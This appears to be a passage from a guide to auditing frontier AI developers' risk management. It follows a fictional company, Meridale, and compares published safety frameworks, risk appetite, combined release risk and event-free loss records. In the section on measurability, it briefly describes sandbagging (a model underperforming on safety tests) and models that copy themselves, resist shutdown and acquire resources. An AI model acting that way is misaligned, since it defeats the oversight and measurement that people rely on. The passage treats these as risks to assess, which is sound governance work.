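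The auditors should conclude that Meridale does not reliably assess new risks before its next release, and that the failures they found concern its least familiar and potentially deadliest risks. Six signals are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that Meridale can release a model before assessing a serious signal, without anyone deciding to accept that. The auditors should not conclude that the releases were unsafe, because a proper assessment might have found that the models lacked the relevant abilities.

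Managers could fairly object that no company can delay a release for every alarming paper, so the auditors recommend that a qualified person review all open signals before each release and record whether any justifies waiting. Most signals would probably take a few minutes to review.

### How frontier AI developers add a risk category

Developers publish rules for changing the categories in their safety frameworks, and auditors can ask the same questions about those rules. A framework should list fewer risks than a risk register, because each category usually commits the company to tests and safeguards, but a risk left out of the framework still belongs on the register.

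The strictest entry conditions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI currently has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It tests for these abilities at each major release. To qualify as a Tracked Category, a risk must be:

- plausible, so that OpenAI can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm
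- severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- new, in that nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- immediate in its harm, or impossible to remedy.

An ability that doesn't meet all five conditions can still become a "Research Category" if it could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to study these abilities and develop ways to measure them.

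In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The table compares both OpenAI documents with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind |
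|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a risk listed? | All five conditions | A foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident | Early research suggesting that significant or severe risks are most likely in that area |
| Who can change the list? | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and company leaders decide | The same group, executives, and heads of safety, security, compliance and legal work can propose updates | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
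| What triggers a review? | "Significant new information", or a periodic review | A yearly assessment, with attention to new laws, abilities and incidents | A yearly review, or reason to think the framework is no longer adequate |
| Where do uncertain risks go? | Research Categories | Provisional risk levels that OpenAI calls "exploratory" | Further research; misalignment was an "exploratory" area until April 2026 |

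The triggers have the same weakness as Meridale's, because they prompt a review only when someone already suspects that a framework is inadequate. A yearly review is a useful backstop, and Google DeepMind has exceeded that minimum by publishing new versions of its framework seven to nine months apart.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how a junior employee's concern would reach these lists. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation of the Preparedness Framework or a problem in carrying it out, but a danger that nobody has listed doesn't violate the framework. At Google DeepMind, an outsider can't tell which body would decide to add a category. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes the governance section as thin and says the company relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. An internal auditor could ask to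 see the company's unpublished rules and then trace a few employees' concerns through them.

Anthropic has taken a different direction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organization on AI governance, explains that the company's first policy set required safeguards for each level of model ability and committed it to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026. Much of the version that took effect in July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns regular Risk Reports and how outsiders review them. Anthropic says that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request such reviews and must approve the reviewers.

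Outside reviewers could notice a danger that everyone inside the company has missed, but only if they are free to look beyond the risks in the Risk Report. An auditor at Anthropic should check whether the reviewers' terms of engagement give them that freedom. The auditor could also record when each danger first appeared in a Risk Report and compare that date with the earliest outside evidence, as in the six-signal test.

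A company can list a risk category and still miss important risks within it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its training for two weeks. The reasons included an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which left out some training and other internal runs in which models used tools. Cybersecurity was already a Tracked Category, so an auditor who checked only the list of categories would have found nothing wrong.

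### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet parts of the EU AI Act. Companies that sign the code commit to identifying "systemic" risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models) before they put such a model on the EU market.

The company first lists risks that the model could pose, for example to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It draws on outside research and on what it knows about the model and similar ones, including past incidents. It then analyzes the features of each risk and decides which risks are systemic. Regardless of this analysis, the Code requires it to treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Finally, it writes scenarios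 for how each systemic risk could come about.

This design has a clear advantage over relying on the company's own conditions, because managers can't drop any of the four specified risks by deciding that it doesn't qualify. The open-ended search is meant to find other risks. But OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists exactly the same four categories, and Google DeepMind's list is very similar, with AI research and misalignment in place of loss of control.

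These may be the four most serious risks, and a company can search widely without publishing everything it considered. To check whether it did, an internal auditor can ask for the longer list of risks that the company started with. If the list contains only these four, or if staff wrote it after choosing the categories, the company probably skipped the search.

### Requiring that a risk be measurable

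As of September 1, 2026, OpenAI apparently still required tracked risks to be measurable. That day, in *Path to Astra*, it classified Astra under the Preparedness Framework and linked to its announcement of the 2025 version. OpenAI had said in August that it would "evolve" the framework, so auditors should check for a newer version before citing this requirement.

There is a good case for this condition. If a company promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, nobody can check the promise without a way to measure that ability. The condition also discourages managers from adding vague categories that sound responsible but commit no one to anything.

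However, it can exclude a serious risk because of a gap in the company's knowledge. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to its Research Categories. It said it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting because much of the relevant information is secret. It also cited physical barriers, such as limited access to nuclear material. These barriers suggest the risk is less likely, but the secrecy only suggests that OpenAI can't tell how likely it is.

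Other Research Categories include abilities that could make measurement itself unreliable, such as "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on safety tests than it would in real use. A model that did this well could make many dangerous abilities look weaker than they are. OpenAI's possible responses include assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could really do. Another Research Category covers models that can copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI considers its account of how such models would cause harm too undeveloped for the category to be tracked.

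The condition also gives a company a reason to spend less on developing tests. Its ability to measure a risk depends partly on that spending, and a successful test could oblige it to pay for safeguards or delay a release. OpenAI says it is investing in these tests. For each Research Category, an auditor could check who is developing a test, what budget they have and when they expect to finish. These checks matter because OpenAI promises to review the categories only "periodically".

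Conditions other than measurability can also exclude a risk. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, mainly because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It now deals with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a company representative as saying that Google DeepMind had developed new tests for it. The two companies reached opposite decisions about much the same danger, which suggests that the conditions for including a risk matter a great deal.

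OpenAI has since listed both nuclear risks and harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, although it still can't fully study nuclear risks and says its method for assessing manipulation is at an early stage. So a company can list a risk before it has a good test for it. Listing a risk at least means that it comes up for review every year and someone has to explain the lack of progress. A defender of the measurability condition could still argue that listing manipulation has changed little, since OpenAI has set no detailed levels for it and expects to rely largely on monitoring after release.

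The best solution is probably to separate the decision to list a risk from the promise to act when it reaches a measured level. A plausible route to serious harm should be enough to list a risk on the register, with an owner and a review date. The company can add measured levels once it has a reliable test. Until then, it can be cautious, as OpenAI has sometimes been in treating a model as having reached a level because it could not rule that out.

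Suppose Meridale copies OpenAI's five conditions for including a risk into its safety framework. In August, its safety committee considers whether a model could persuade employees to break security rules, and leaves the risk out of the framework because nobody has a test for it. The auditors can accept that decision. They then check the risk register and the list of research projects, find the risk in neither, and report that Meridale has stopped looking at a risk it meant only to exclude from the framework.

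## Testing whether decisions match risk appetite

A company can find its risks promptly and still take more risk than its board agreed to. Meridale did so in the second quarter, when managers shipped a release on schedule despite nine hours of downtime. In November the auditors set out to learn how often managers exceed the level of risk the board has accepted.

### Appetite, tolerance, capacity and limits

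Under Principle 7, COSO expects an organization to define its risk appetite in the context of creating, preserving and realizing value. A company therefore decides how much risk to accept partly based on what it hopes to gain, and the smallest appetite isn't automatically the best. In COSO's *Risk Appetite* (2020), Frank Martens and Larry Rittenberg link appetite to the risk a company needs to take as well as the risk it is willing to take. Meridale, for example, can't release new models without accepting some outages.

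The table shows how appetite relates to three similar terms, using invented figures for Meridale's outages.

| Term | Meaning | Meridale's outages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The risk the company is willing to accept | Short interruptions, in order to release quickly |
| Risk tolerance | The acceptable variation around one objective | Up to four hours of downtime a quarter |
| Risk capacity | The most risk the company could absorb | About 60 hours a quarter, after which so many customers could cancel that Meridale would run out of cash |
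| Risk limit | A working threshold at which staff must act | At three hours, engineers stop all optional changes until the quarter ends |

The IIA glossary defines risk appetite and risk tolerance, but not capacity, which is a COSO term, or "limit", which risk departments use in several ways. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a GovAI paper, uses "risk thresholds" to mean the highest level of estimated risk that is acceptable, and notes that other writers call these "risk limits", "tolerability limits" or "risk tolerances". An auditor should therefore start with the company's own definitions.

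The point at which staff act should also be below the board's tolerance, which should be below what the company could survive. Meridale's engineers act at three hours, the board's tolerance is four and the company could survive 60. If the board had set a tolerance of 80 hours, it would have approved a level of risk that could ruin the company, and an auditor could spot this in a few minutes.

Risk capacity is much less useful for catastrophic risk, because it measures only what the company can absorb, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

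### Testing the statement and the decisions

The auditors first check whether Meridale has a risk appetite statement. It has a two-page statement, mostly about outages, money and lawsuits. On catastrophic risk, the board wrote only that Meridale has "no appetite" for it. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers necessarily accept some risk when they decide to release a model. Meridale's managers would have to stop releasing models to comply with the board's sentence, and they have ignored it instead.

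After the auditors report this, the board sets a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe, which it defines as an event that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without a Meridale model. The auditors can point out that the old statement was unusable, but they don't choose the new limit, because they will later test decisions against it.

They then check whether the board really approved the statement. The book chapter *Risk Appetite* reports that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision advises bank boards to approve and review a statement of the nature, types and levels of operational risk they will take. Meridale's minutes show that the board approved the old statement in a single vote with 14 other items, and that four of the seven directors have since left. The vote counts as approval, but it is poor evidence that the current directors agree with the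 statement or have even read it.

COSO wants risk appetite to be flexible enough to adapt to changing conditions. In its *Risk management standard*, the mining company Rio Tinto likewise expects leaders to review an appetite that may change over time. But managers could use this flexibility to excuse a decision they have already made, so the auditors should also compare the date each change was approved with the dates of the decisions that relied on it.

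The statement also has to be measurable to be useful in an audit. The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) suggests writing a simple statement for each major risk, choosing indicators for it and setting thresholds for them. GARP prefers forward-looking indicators but acknowledges that many organizations have only backward-looking ones. Meridale's hours of downtime are a backward-looking indicator, but the share of its traffic that depends on one data center would give some warning of an outage.

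For catastrophes, a backward-looking indicator would stay at zero until one happened. Meridale could instead track how often testers get past its safeguards, how long repairs take and how many people can copy the model's weights. None of these gives the yearly probability that the board set a limit on. A separate problem is how much evidence could ever support so small a number.

The board also has to specify what it means by "a year". Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would fit the business cycle, but warn that developing a biological weapon may take several years. If Meridale counted only deaths within 12 months, it would leave out an attack that someone began planning with its model and carried out two years later. The board decides to count any catastrophe that results from a year's use of its models, whenever the deaths occur.

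The auditors can only now test whether decisions follow the statement. They choose 12 decisions from the past year, including releases and contracts. They include two decisions to postpone security repairs among the 12, because managers who postpone a repair also accept a risk. Rio Tinto requires its leaders to confirm the risk appetite for the decision at hand, and Meridale's auditors similarly check whether managers compared the risk with the relevant tolerance before deciding. Managers did so in seven cases. In three they made the comparison afterward, and in two they never made it.

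The conclusion of all three late comparisons was that the risk had been acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting a threshold in advance makes this harder. The auditors therefore count a late comparison as a failure even if its conclusion was right.

Finally, the auditors trace what happened after each breach. When downtime passed four hours in May, the head of operations knew the same day and the chief executive knew within a week, but the board heard about it only from the auditors. Everyone involved had assumed someone else would tell the board. An automatic message to the board's secretary would be a simple fix.

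These tests have to come in roughly this order. If Meridale still had its old sentence about catastrophic risk, the auditors could not have usefully tested any release against it. In that case, they should report that nobody can tell whether decisions match the appetite, which is a much more serious finding than a few breaches.

### When managers accept too much risk

Standard 11.5 tells the chief audit executive what to do about a risk that managers should not have accepted. The IIA sets out the procedure as follows:

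1. The chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted a level of risk above the company's risk appetite or risk tolerance.
2. The executive discusses it with senior management.
3. If the executive determines that senior management has not resolved the matter, the executive must take it to the board.

The chief audit executive is not responsible for resolving the risk, so a risky release can go ahead even if the executive follows the standard perfectly.

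Managers rarely announce that they have accepted too much risk, so the IIA suggests looking at how they respond to findings and whether they carry out agreed actions. Under Standard 15.2, if managers miss an agreed date, the auditors must obtain and document an explanation. The chief audit executive must then decide whether senior management, "by delay or inaction", has accepted a risk above the organization's risk tolerance.

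At Meridale, managers agreed after the May audit to write a one-page note on risks before signing any major contract. They promised to start by September 1. By November the sales team has signed four contracts without notes, including one with an ambulance service, and the head of sales explains that somebody is redesigning the template. Nobody decided to accept the risk to patients, but the chief audit executive concludes that management has accepted it in practice by delaying. The chief executive promises to fix the problem in January. Ambulance crews are already using the model, so the chief audit executive treats the matter as unresolved and tells the board.

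Another chief audit executive might have waited until January, because the IIA's procedure sets no deadline and leaves it to judgment whether a case counts as "resolved". The consultancy Grant Thornton, in slides on the IIA standards, suggests agreeing with the board on how to document and communicate such cases. Meridale's board could require the chief audit executive to report any unresolved danger to life within ten working days, so that the executive need not negotiate the timing with the people responsible for the delay.

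The 2017 version of the rule applied when managers accepted a risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization". The newer reference to appetite and tolerance is clearer, and managers will find it harder to dismiss as the auditor's opinion. But it helps less at a company whose board has never set an appetite for the risk in question. The chief audit executive could still rely on the opening line of Standard 11.5, which doesn't mention appetite and requires the executive to communicate "unacceptable levels of risk".

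### When the board accepts the risk

Suppose the directors discuss the ambulance contract and decide to accept the risk until January. They set the tolerance, so they can grant an exception to it, and the procedure in Standard 11.5 ends with them. The chief audit executive can make sure the directors know what they are accepting. The minutes should record the danger, who might be hurt, how uncertain the estimate is and when the exception ends.

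Even after the board's acceptance, auditors who determine that the company is exposed to a significant risk must document and communicate it as a finding under Standard 14.3. If the exception also breaks a law or a promise in Meridale's safety framework, the auditors can report that too, because it is still a breach even with the board's approval.

Taking the matter outside the company is much harder. Standard 5.2 forbids auditors from disclosing confidential information to unauthorized parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so. Under Standard 11.3, the chief audit executive must also seek advice from lawyers or senior management, as required, before releasing a final report to outsiders. Unless a law provides another option, the chief audit executive can object, ask for the objection to be recorded in the minutes and perhaps resign.

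This arrangement makes sense when the company's owners would bear the loss, because they choose the directors. But the patients in the ambulances have no say in who Meridale's directors are. Separately, the directors may depend on a founder who wants the contract, so the arrangement may not be very independent.

### Four releases and one limit

Managers can also exceed the board's risk appetite together, even if each approves only risks that are acceptable individually. Under Principle 14, COSO expects a company to develop a portfolio view of risk, in which managers compare the company's combined risks with its appetite. The University of Montana's *COSO ERM Framework Overview* places this step after the company has chosen its responses to individual risks.

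Meridale plans four releases next year that will give its models new abilities. The risk staff estimate that each one, with its safeguards, will add 3 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. For simplicity, suppose Meridale's existing models add nothing. The board's limit is 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000.

| Release | Added yearly chance | Total for all models in use | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
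| January | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| April | 3 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| July | 3 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| October | 3 in 100,000 | 12 in 100,000 | 10 in 100,000 |

A manager approves each Meridale release after comparing its figure of 3 with the limit of 10. Each comparison is correct, but nobody is responsible for adding the figures up, and by October the total will exceed the limit by a fifth.

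Adding the four probabilities slightly overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, since two could happen in the same year. If the risks are independent, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)⁴, or about 11.9995 in 100,000 rather than 12. The difference is too small to matter here.

Whether the risks are separate matters more. Managers might argue that the same few terrorists would misuse whichever model was available, so four models are hardly more dangerous than one. If this were completely true, the total would be only 3 in 100,000. But the models could be more dangerous together, for example if one supplied pathogen instructions and another helped with laboratory orders, and four separate estimates would miss this added risk. The auditors should ask for evidence before accepting any total well below 12 in 100,000.

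Counting by calendar year could also hide the problem. If Meridale releases models on the first day of January, April, July and October, they will be in use for 12, nine, six and three months of that year. The total is 30 months, or two and a half years of use, which gives a chance of 7.5 in 100,000. Managers could truthfully report that the year was within the limit, but the following year would start at a yearly rate of 12 in 100,000 even if Meridale released nothing new. A better test is to recalculate the yearly rate before each release, counting every model still in use.

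American rules for rocket launches are an example of how to divide a limit properly. Koessler and colleagues describe how regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. The regulators later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the earlier total of 90. Meridale's managers instead gave the whole limit to every release.

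If Meridale divided its limit equally, each release would get 2.5 in 100,000, and the January release would need better safeguards before it went out. Managers could instead keep a running total and withdraw the January model when the October one is ready, which would bring the total back to 9 in 100,000. A running total is more flexible, but it favors whoever releases first. The October team would have to wait even though its model is no more dangerous than the others.

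Management is responsible for choosing between these options. The auditors check that somebody tracks the total risk and can stop a release that would push it above the risk appetite. If managers approve the October release anyway, management as a whole has accepted more risk than the appetite allows, and the chief audit executive should start the procedure in Standard 11.5.

### Whether capability thresholds are a risk appetite

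The thresholds in safety frameworks are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must add safeguards or take other action. Koessler and colleagues contrast these with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm and may be called risk appetite in other settings. In 2024, they found that developers did not seem to have clear risk thresholds.

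Later company documents partly address this, because OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident. But these definitions do not set a maximum probability. A board that adopted them would still have to decide whether to accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only 1 in a million.

In COSO's terms, a capability threshold looks more like Meridale's three-hour limit on downtime than like a risk appetite. Staff can measure whether a model has reached the threshold, and they have to act when it has. But a risk appetite should define how much risk the company will accept once the safeguards are in place, and a capability threshold doesn't do that.

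A model's ability is also an imperfect guide to risk, because the danger depends partly on how many people want to cause harm, whether they can get access to the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues add that developers seem to focus more on whether a model could cause a disaster than on how likely this is. This can make a threshold stricter than necessary. A company could also accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing, because nobody has converted the two thresholds into the same units.

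"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that a company first set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Staff connect the two types of threshold by building a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI model's capability to the harm.

A very simple risk model for Meridale, with invented numbers, might work as follows. The board allots a 2 in 100,000 chance from its yearly risk limit to biological attacks. Experts estimate a 1 in 100 chance each year that a group with access to the model attempts an attack that could kill 1,000 people. If the model raises the group's chance of success by *p*, the added risk is 0.01 × *p*. To keep this within 0.00002, *p* can't exceed 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Meridale would need safeguards for any model that raises the chance of success by more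 than that.

Suppose the safeguards block nine groups in ten from getting this help. The added risk falls to 0.01 × 0.1 × *p*, and the model could raise the chance of success by up to 2 percentage points and still stay within the limit. An auditor can check each step of this reasoning to see where the capability threshold came from and how sensitive it is to its assumptions. If the chance of an attempt were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, both thresholds would have to be a tenth as high.

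Koessler and colleagues accept that such estimates are unreliable, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that thresholds encourage companies to produce low estimates. Someone at Meridale who knows that the limit is 10 in 100,000 has an obvious reason to arrive at 3. The auditors can compare early drafts of the estimates with the final versions and ask why any estimate fell. Koessler and colleagues suggest using more varied and external assessors, or dividing each estimate among several people so that no one person controls the result.

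Capability thresholds alone are not a risk appetite, although a board that approves them implicitly accepts the remaining risk. An auditor could ask each director privately how much risk that is. If one answers 1 in a million and another 1 in 500, the board approved the thresholds without agreeing on a risk appetite.

### Michael Power's criticism

Some critics doubt that a company can have a single risk appetite. In *The risk management of nothing*, Power (2009) argues that an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He says boards and regulators should see risk appetite as the result of a continuing process within the organization that involves values as much as measurements.

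*The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), Eight to Late's blog review of the paper, explains that the standard picture treats risk management like a thermostat, where the board sets a level of risk and managers correct any departure from it. Power objects that people in different parts of a company want different amounts of risk and may not agree on what counts as a risk. He would have them negotiate their differences openly, which he calls "risk appetizing". He also thinks that documenting controls comforts people and takes up time they could spend imagining what might go wrong. Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *A futility, perversity and jeopardy critique of "risk appetite"*, make a related complaint about the word "appetite" itself. They argue that when a metaphor becomes dominant in an organization, people may uncritically accept the reasoning built into it.

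Much of this applies to Meridale. Its salespeople and model testers would probably accept very different levels of risk, and the directors' single figure would not show the difference. Meridale could also pass most of the auditors' tests with good paperwork, even if nobody had thought hard about the 1 in 10,000 figure before voting for it.

But discussion can't replace a numerical limit. The auditors noticed that four individually acceptable releases added up to an unacceptable total only because the board had set one. Without it, managers could have discussed each release carefully, approved all four and never discovered the problem. Open negotiation also tends to favor senior people and those with a deadline, and a junior tester who objects to a release is in a stronger position with a limit to point to.

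The two approaches work better together. Meridale's board could hear from testers, salespeople and outside experts, record their disagreements, set the limit and then hold managers to it. Auditors can check who took part and whether the board heard any views it disliked.

Power also argues that enterprise risk management can't represent how organizations depend on one another, and that the security it offers is "at worst" illusory. COSO's portfolio view is only a partial answer because it covers only one company's risks. If ten developers each kept to Meridale's limit, the public could face a combined chance of about 1 in 1,000 a year, while each board could report that it was within its appetite.

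### People who never agreed to the risk

There is also a moral objection to judging catastrophic risks by a company's own risk appetite. A company may risk its own money because its owners have agreed to this and will bear the loss. But when Meridale's board tolerates a small chance of killing 1,000 people, it accepts that risk on behalf of strangers, most of whom will get little or none of the profit. The IIA defines risk appetite by what the organization is willing to accept, so a reckless board would count as having a large appetite.

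The American Society of Safety Professionals' *Risk Acceptance and the Ethics of Safety* reports a similar view. One speaker says that the people most affected should mainly determine what risk is acceptable, but that managers should make the final decision because they will be held most accountable. This could work in a factory, where a manager can ask the workers, but Meridale could not ask everyone a pathogen might reach, or compensate them.

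The objection would also rule out airlines, chemical plants and most roads if it required every person's consent. Societies allow people to impose some risk on each other, usually within limits that public authorities set. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Safety specialists call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

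Meridale's limit of 1 in 10,000 is much looser than the similar upper nuclear figure, because it applies to an event that kills at least 1,000 people rather than to the death of one individual. For events of that size, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. One British standard in the survey, for transporting dangerous substances, treats 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. Meridale could therefore stay within its risk appetite while accepting 100 times the highest acceptable chance in that range.

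The directors should see this comparison before they vote, and an auditor can ask whether anyone showed it to them. The comparison doesn't prove that Meridale's limit is wrong, because the levels of risk that regulators accept in the survey differ by a factor of 100,000, and a very useful technology may justify more risk.

Having regulators set the limit would best answer the objection. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set it. A regulator answers to the public at least indirectly, can apply one limit to competing companies and can consider their combined risk. It can also protect vulnerable people. American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals, and a similar rule would suit Meridale's ambulance contract.

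Regulation has gaps too. A national regulator represents one country, while a pathogen or a cyberattack could harm people anywhere. A regulator also needs expertise and access to check the company's estimates. And if a law requires developers to manage severe risks but sets no numerical limit, the company still makes the hardest choice, which is how much risk to accept.

Until regulators set a numerical risk limit, a developer can at least justify its own in public. It could publish the limit, its estimate of the total risk and its reasons, then answer objections before the next release. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals in the 1980s. Consultation is weaker than consent, since a company can proceed despite objections, but outsiders would learn what risk the company is imposing on them and could ask lawmakers to intervene.

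When a company justifies its risk limit publicly, auditors can also check whether the published limit is the one the board uses, whether the company disclosed the total of 12 in 100,000 or only the four figures of 3 that add up to it, and whether it answered its critics. They can also check that managers don't treat the unused part of the limit as an allowance. Rio Tinto requires its managers to keep health and safety risks as low as reasonably practicable. On the same principle, if a cheap safeguard would cut Meridale's total from 9 to 5 in 100,000, managers should adopt it even though 9 is within the limit.

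If Meridale stays below 10 in 100,000, the auditors can report that its decisions were within the board's limit, but they should not call the risk acceptable. They have not tested that, and nobody has asked the people most exposed to the risk whether they accept it.

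## Auditing risks that have no loss history

Meridale's board will accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, and the risk staff estimate that each planned release adds 3 in 100,000. The auditors have compared these figures, but they also need to know what supports them. They could check an estimate for outages against the incident log, but the log contains no catastrophes because Meridale has not caused one in the five years it has sold access to its models.

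### What five event-free years show

Suppose catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in T years is then e^(−λT). Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for λ to find the highest rate that reasonably fits an event-free record. The result, called the 95% upper bound, is ln(20) / T, or about 3 / T.

With five event-free years, the bound is 3 / 5, or 0.6 catastrophes a year, so Meridale's record alone can't rule out one every 20 months. Nobody thinks the true rate is that high, but the reasons come from outside that record. For the record alone to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 a year, Meridale would need 3 / 0.0001, or about 30,000 event-free years, under unchanged conditions.

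| True yearly rate | Chance of five years without an event |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% |

The last two rows pose a problem for a board. Suppose a director initially considers annual rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally plausible. After five years without an event, the director should give the lower rate a probability of 51%, so the record barely helps the director choose between two rates that differ by a factor of 100.

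Combining records from several companies helps a little. Ten similar developers with five event-free years each would have 50 between them, which lowers the bound to 0.06 a year. But conditions change even within one company. If Meridale's newest model is six months old and much more capable than the last one, arguably only those six months count, and the bound rises to 6 a year.

### Where the audit depends on past losses

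Auditors use past losses at four points in an ordinary audit, often without noticing.

| Step | How auditors use past losses | What they can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to audit | Areas with frequent or costly incidents come first | Possible harm, recent changes and untested safeguards |
| Checking likelihood and impact ratings | Past frequency and cost show whether the ratings are plausible | Ranges, scenarios and expert estimates |
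| Checking the register against experience | They compare the causes of incidents with earlier registers | Near misses and an independent list of risks |
| Judging a finding's significance | They estimate how often the gap will cause a loss, and how large | The safeguards that would still work |

Mistakes in the first step do the most damage if nobody corrects them, because an area left out of the audit plan gets no testing. Meridale's draft plan for next year gives 900 hours to service reliability and 100 to biological misuse. The chief audit executive had scored each area partly by its incidents over the past two years, so reliability, with 14 outages, came first and biological misuse came last. Replacing the incident score with one for the worst plausible harm moves biological misuse to the top. Reliability still gets 500 hours, because outages do happen and hospitals depend on the service.

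### Severity under Principle 11

COSO's Principle 11 calls for an organization to assess the severity of risk, which companies usually do by rating likelihood and impact. COSO's 2018 guidance on environmental, social and governance risks acknowledges that people often base these ratings on historical data, which may not exist for new risks. The guidance quotes the reinsurer Swiss Re, which says that predicting losses with several causes requires either a sound understanding of cause and effect or a detailed loss history, and that "the risks of the future have neither of the two."

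The usual likelihood scales also don't go low enough for catastrophic risks. In the 2018 guidance, the lowest rating in the example scale covers events that happen once every five to ten years. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), an earlier COSO paper, has a lowest rating of 1, or "rare", for events that happen once in 100 years or less. Meridale's chance of a catastrophe could rise from the board's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100, and its rating on that scale would still be 1.

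Multiplying the ratings makes this worse. A catastrophe rated 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood scores 5, while Meridale's outages, rated 2 for impact and 5 for likelihood, score 10. The outages therefore rank as twice as serious as mass death. Curtis and Carey warn that such ratings are only labels and unsuitable for arithmetic, although they accept that some companies multiply them to get a first ranking. They also describe heat maps that give impact more weight than likelihood, which would help here.

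Using probabilities instead of ratings solves only part of the problem. Luttenton and colleagues point out that likelihood times impact gives roughly the average loss, while many board decisions depend on extreme outcomes. A 1 in 10 annual chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of 1,000 deaths both average 0.1 deaths a year, but few directors would treat them alike. COSO's framework allows for a range of possible impacts, so a company can follow Principle 11 without reducing a risk to one number.

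The example scales in the 2018 guidance define a catastrophic impact by lost earnings, fines and staff turnover. Two other ideas in the guidance suit catastrophic risk better. The first comes from human rights work, where companies judge severity from the point of view of the people harmed and give it slightly more weight than likelihood. The second is to replace likelihood with a rating of vulnerability, meaning how poorly prepared the company is. The guidance describes a transport company that did this after the 2008 financial crisis, planned for a pandemic, and was ready when H1N1 flu spread in 2009. This is a single success story, and many companies must have prepared for events that never happened.

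Vulnerability is useful to auditors because they can check it. On Curtis and Carey's scale, a company is highly vulnerable if it has no crisis plans and has not implemented its responses, and least vulnerable if it has backup responses that it tests regularly. But a company's preparedness doesn't indicate how often anyone will attempt an attack, so no vulnerability rating can show that Meridale is within 1 in 10,000.

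Meridale's register gives the biosecurity entry a likelihood rating of 1, with the comment "no incidents to date". The rating might be right, but the auditors report this as a finding because having no incidents so far would also be consistent with a rate thousands of times higher than the board's limit.

### Judging whether a finding is significant

NJCPA's *The Impact of the New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025) explains that auditors must now give each finding a rating, ranking or other indication of its priority, where before they could just list their findings. The IIA tells them to consider likelihood and impact when they do so.

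Suppose Meridale's auditors discover that staff tested the biological safeguards on one version of a model and released a later version. If the gap were in billing, they could estimate its cost from past errors. They have no such record for this gap, and managers argue for a "low" rating because nothing bad happened, which is the same reasoning as the earlier argument from five event-free years.

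The auditors avoid arguing about likelihood by following a rule they agreed with the board beforehand. Any gap in a safeguard against mass deaths is initially rated "high", however unlikely those deaths seem. This rule has a precedent in the 2018 guidance, which reports that some organizations give top priority to any risk of a significant safety incident, even if they can't put a price on it.

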